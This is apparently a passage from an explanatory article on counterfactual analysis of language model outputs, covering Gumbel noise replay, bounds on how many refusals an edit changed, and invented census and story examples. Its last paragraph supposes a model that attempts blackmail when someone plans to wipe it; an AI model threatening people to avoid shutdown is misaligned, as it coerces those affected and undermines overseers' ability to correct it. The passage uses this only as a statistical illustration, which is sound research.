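"Sorry" has the highest total before the edit and "Sure" has the highest afterward, so the model would have helped in this run if the user had mentioned being a locksmith. In another run, the noise might be 1.20 for "Sorry", 0.50 for "Sure", and unchanged for "Why". The totals for "Sorry" and "Sure" would then be 0.69 and −0.70 before the edit and 0.51 and −0.42 after it, so the model would refuse with or without the edit.

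Over many runs, 10% change from refusing to not refusing, and none change the other way. The edit made "Sorry" less likely relative to both other words, so with the same noise, a run that didn't sample "Sorry" before the edit can't sample it afterward. Since 60% of runs originally ended in a refusal, the edit would have changed one refusal in six.

If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues can generate noise that fits the observed text. They draw a total for the token that was chosen, draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract each token's log-probability to get its noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the result is a probability. In this example, the probability that the edit would have changed a given refusal is one in six.

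Same-noise reruns also require the arithmetic to be exactly reproducible. In the Feynman test, the prompt was never edited, yet the most common text made up 7.8% of the total, so two texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. If an edited prompt gives a different text when the noise is replayed, the researcher should therefore check that the unedited prompt with the same noise reproduces the original text exactly.

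### Between 10% and 90% of runs

Under the Gumbel method, the edit changes the refusal decision in 10% of runs, but the refusal rates alone are compatible with any share from 10% to 90%. The table shows three ways the runs before the edit could be paired with the runs after it.

| How the draws are linked | Refuses both times | Refuses only before | Refuses only after | Refuses neither time | Runs that change |
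|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Independent | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| As opposite as possible | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 90% |

In every row, the model refuses 60% of the time before the edit and 50% after it, so even a million fresh runs of each prompt couldn't show which row is right. In the last row, the edit changes the outcome of nine runs out of ten, but most of these changes cancel out in the totals.

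Experiments that compare randomly assigned groups of people have the same limitation. Nobody can find out how a person's "draws" are linked across two situations, or whether people have anything like them.

With a model, the researcher can look at the sampler's code. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, is a version of the Gumbel method. If that sampler produced the original run, replaying its noise shows what the same program would have done with the edited prompt. If the run came from a company's server with an unknown sampler, a researcher who uses the Gumbel method is assuming that the server used it too.

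### What the Gumbel method assumes

To get a single answer, the method assumes that each token has its own independent noise and that the edit does not change this noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model of human judgment in 1927, in which the appeal of each option fluctuates and a person picks whichever appeals most at that moment. Thurstone used normally distributed fluctuations. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution to reproduce a language model's probabilities exactly.

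These assumptions produce counterfactual stability, the property that keeps reruns close to the original. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that the property's suitability depends on the application and that it can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The property may also fail when a sampler considers only the most likely tokens, a common setting. Chatzi and colleagues also tried the simpler sampler, which lays the probabilities end to end. Replaying its noise gave texts closer to the originals than new draws did, but not as close as those from the Gumbel method.

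*Gumbel Machine* includes a setting that controls how strongly the old noise influences the new text. The setting is useful for producing similar pieces of student writing, but it has no single correct value. If a researcher used such a setting to decide whether a model would still have refused, the answer could depend on the value they picked.

The researcher also has to decide which noise in the rerun corresponds to which noise in the original. Chatzi and colleagues match it by position, so the fortieth token of the rerun gets the noise used for the fortieth token of the original, even if the two texts are about different things by then. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything she loves. When they changed her name to Maeve and reused the noise, the story began the same way, but Maeve wished for her lost love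 to return, and he did. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words of the story.

With this sampler and this noise, the name made the difference between a sad ending and a happy one. But this pair doesn't show that the name Maeve generally leads to happier endings than Lyra. When Chatzi and colleagues reran Maeve's story with new random draws, she found only a box containing the message that the price of eternal youth was never to find it. To learn whether the name affects endings in general, a researcher would need to compare the share of happy endings over many runs with each name, and those runs don't need to share noise.

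Chatzi and colleagues also had Llama 3 8B invent census records, then changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same random draws. Most incomes stayed the same or fell when men were changed to women, and stayed the same or rose when women were changed to men. The original records would not have revealed this, because men and women had the same median income. Rerunning the edited records with new random draws could also detect an average effect of sex on income. Only the claim that a particular invented woman would have earned more as a man depends on the sampler.

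Sharing noise can also affect conclusions about groups of runs, if those conclusions depend on how answers are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues examined comparisons in which a judge sees two models' answers side by side and picks the better one. With more than two models, shared and separate noise can produce different rankings, even with unlimited samples. A study that reports how often an edit made an answer more favorable has the same problem, because that proportion depends on which original answer is paired with which edited one.

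### Claims about one run that need no sampler

Sometimes the two response distributions are far enough apart to support a claim about individual runs without any assumption about the sampler. Let p be the probability of an outcome before an edit and q its probability after the edit. Among the runs that had the outcome, the share in which the edit would have prevented it lies between

(p − q)/p and (1 − q)/p,

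with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For the refusals, p is 0.60 and q is 0.50, so the share is between 17% and 83%. The Gumbel method gives the lowest value in this range, so a researcher who relies on it may understate how many individual refusals depended on the edit.

The range is much narrower when the edit almost eliminates the outcome. Suppose that a model attempts blackmail in 60% of runs when someone plans to wipe it and in 5% when nobody does. At least about 92% of the threats would not have occurred without the planned wipe, however the sampler links the two conditions. A researcher who had recorded none of the random draws could still say that a threat picked at random from these runs very probably depended on the plan.
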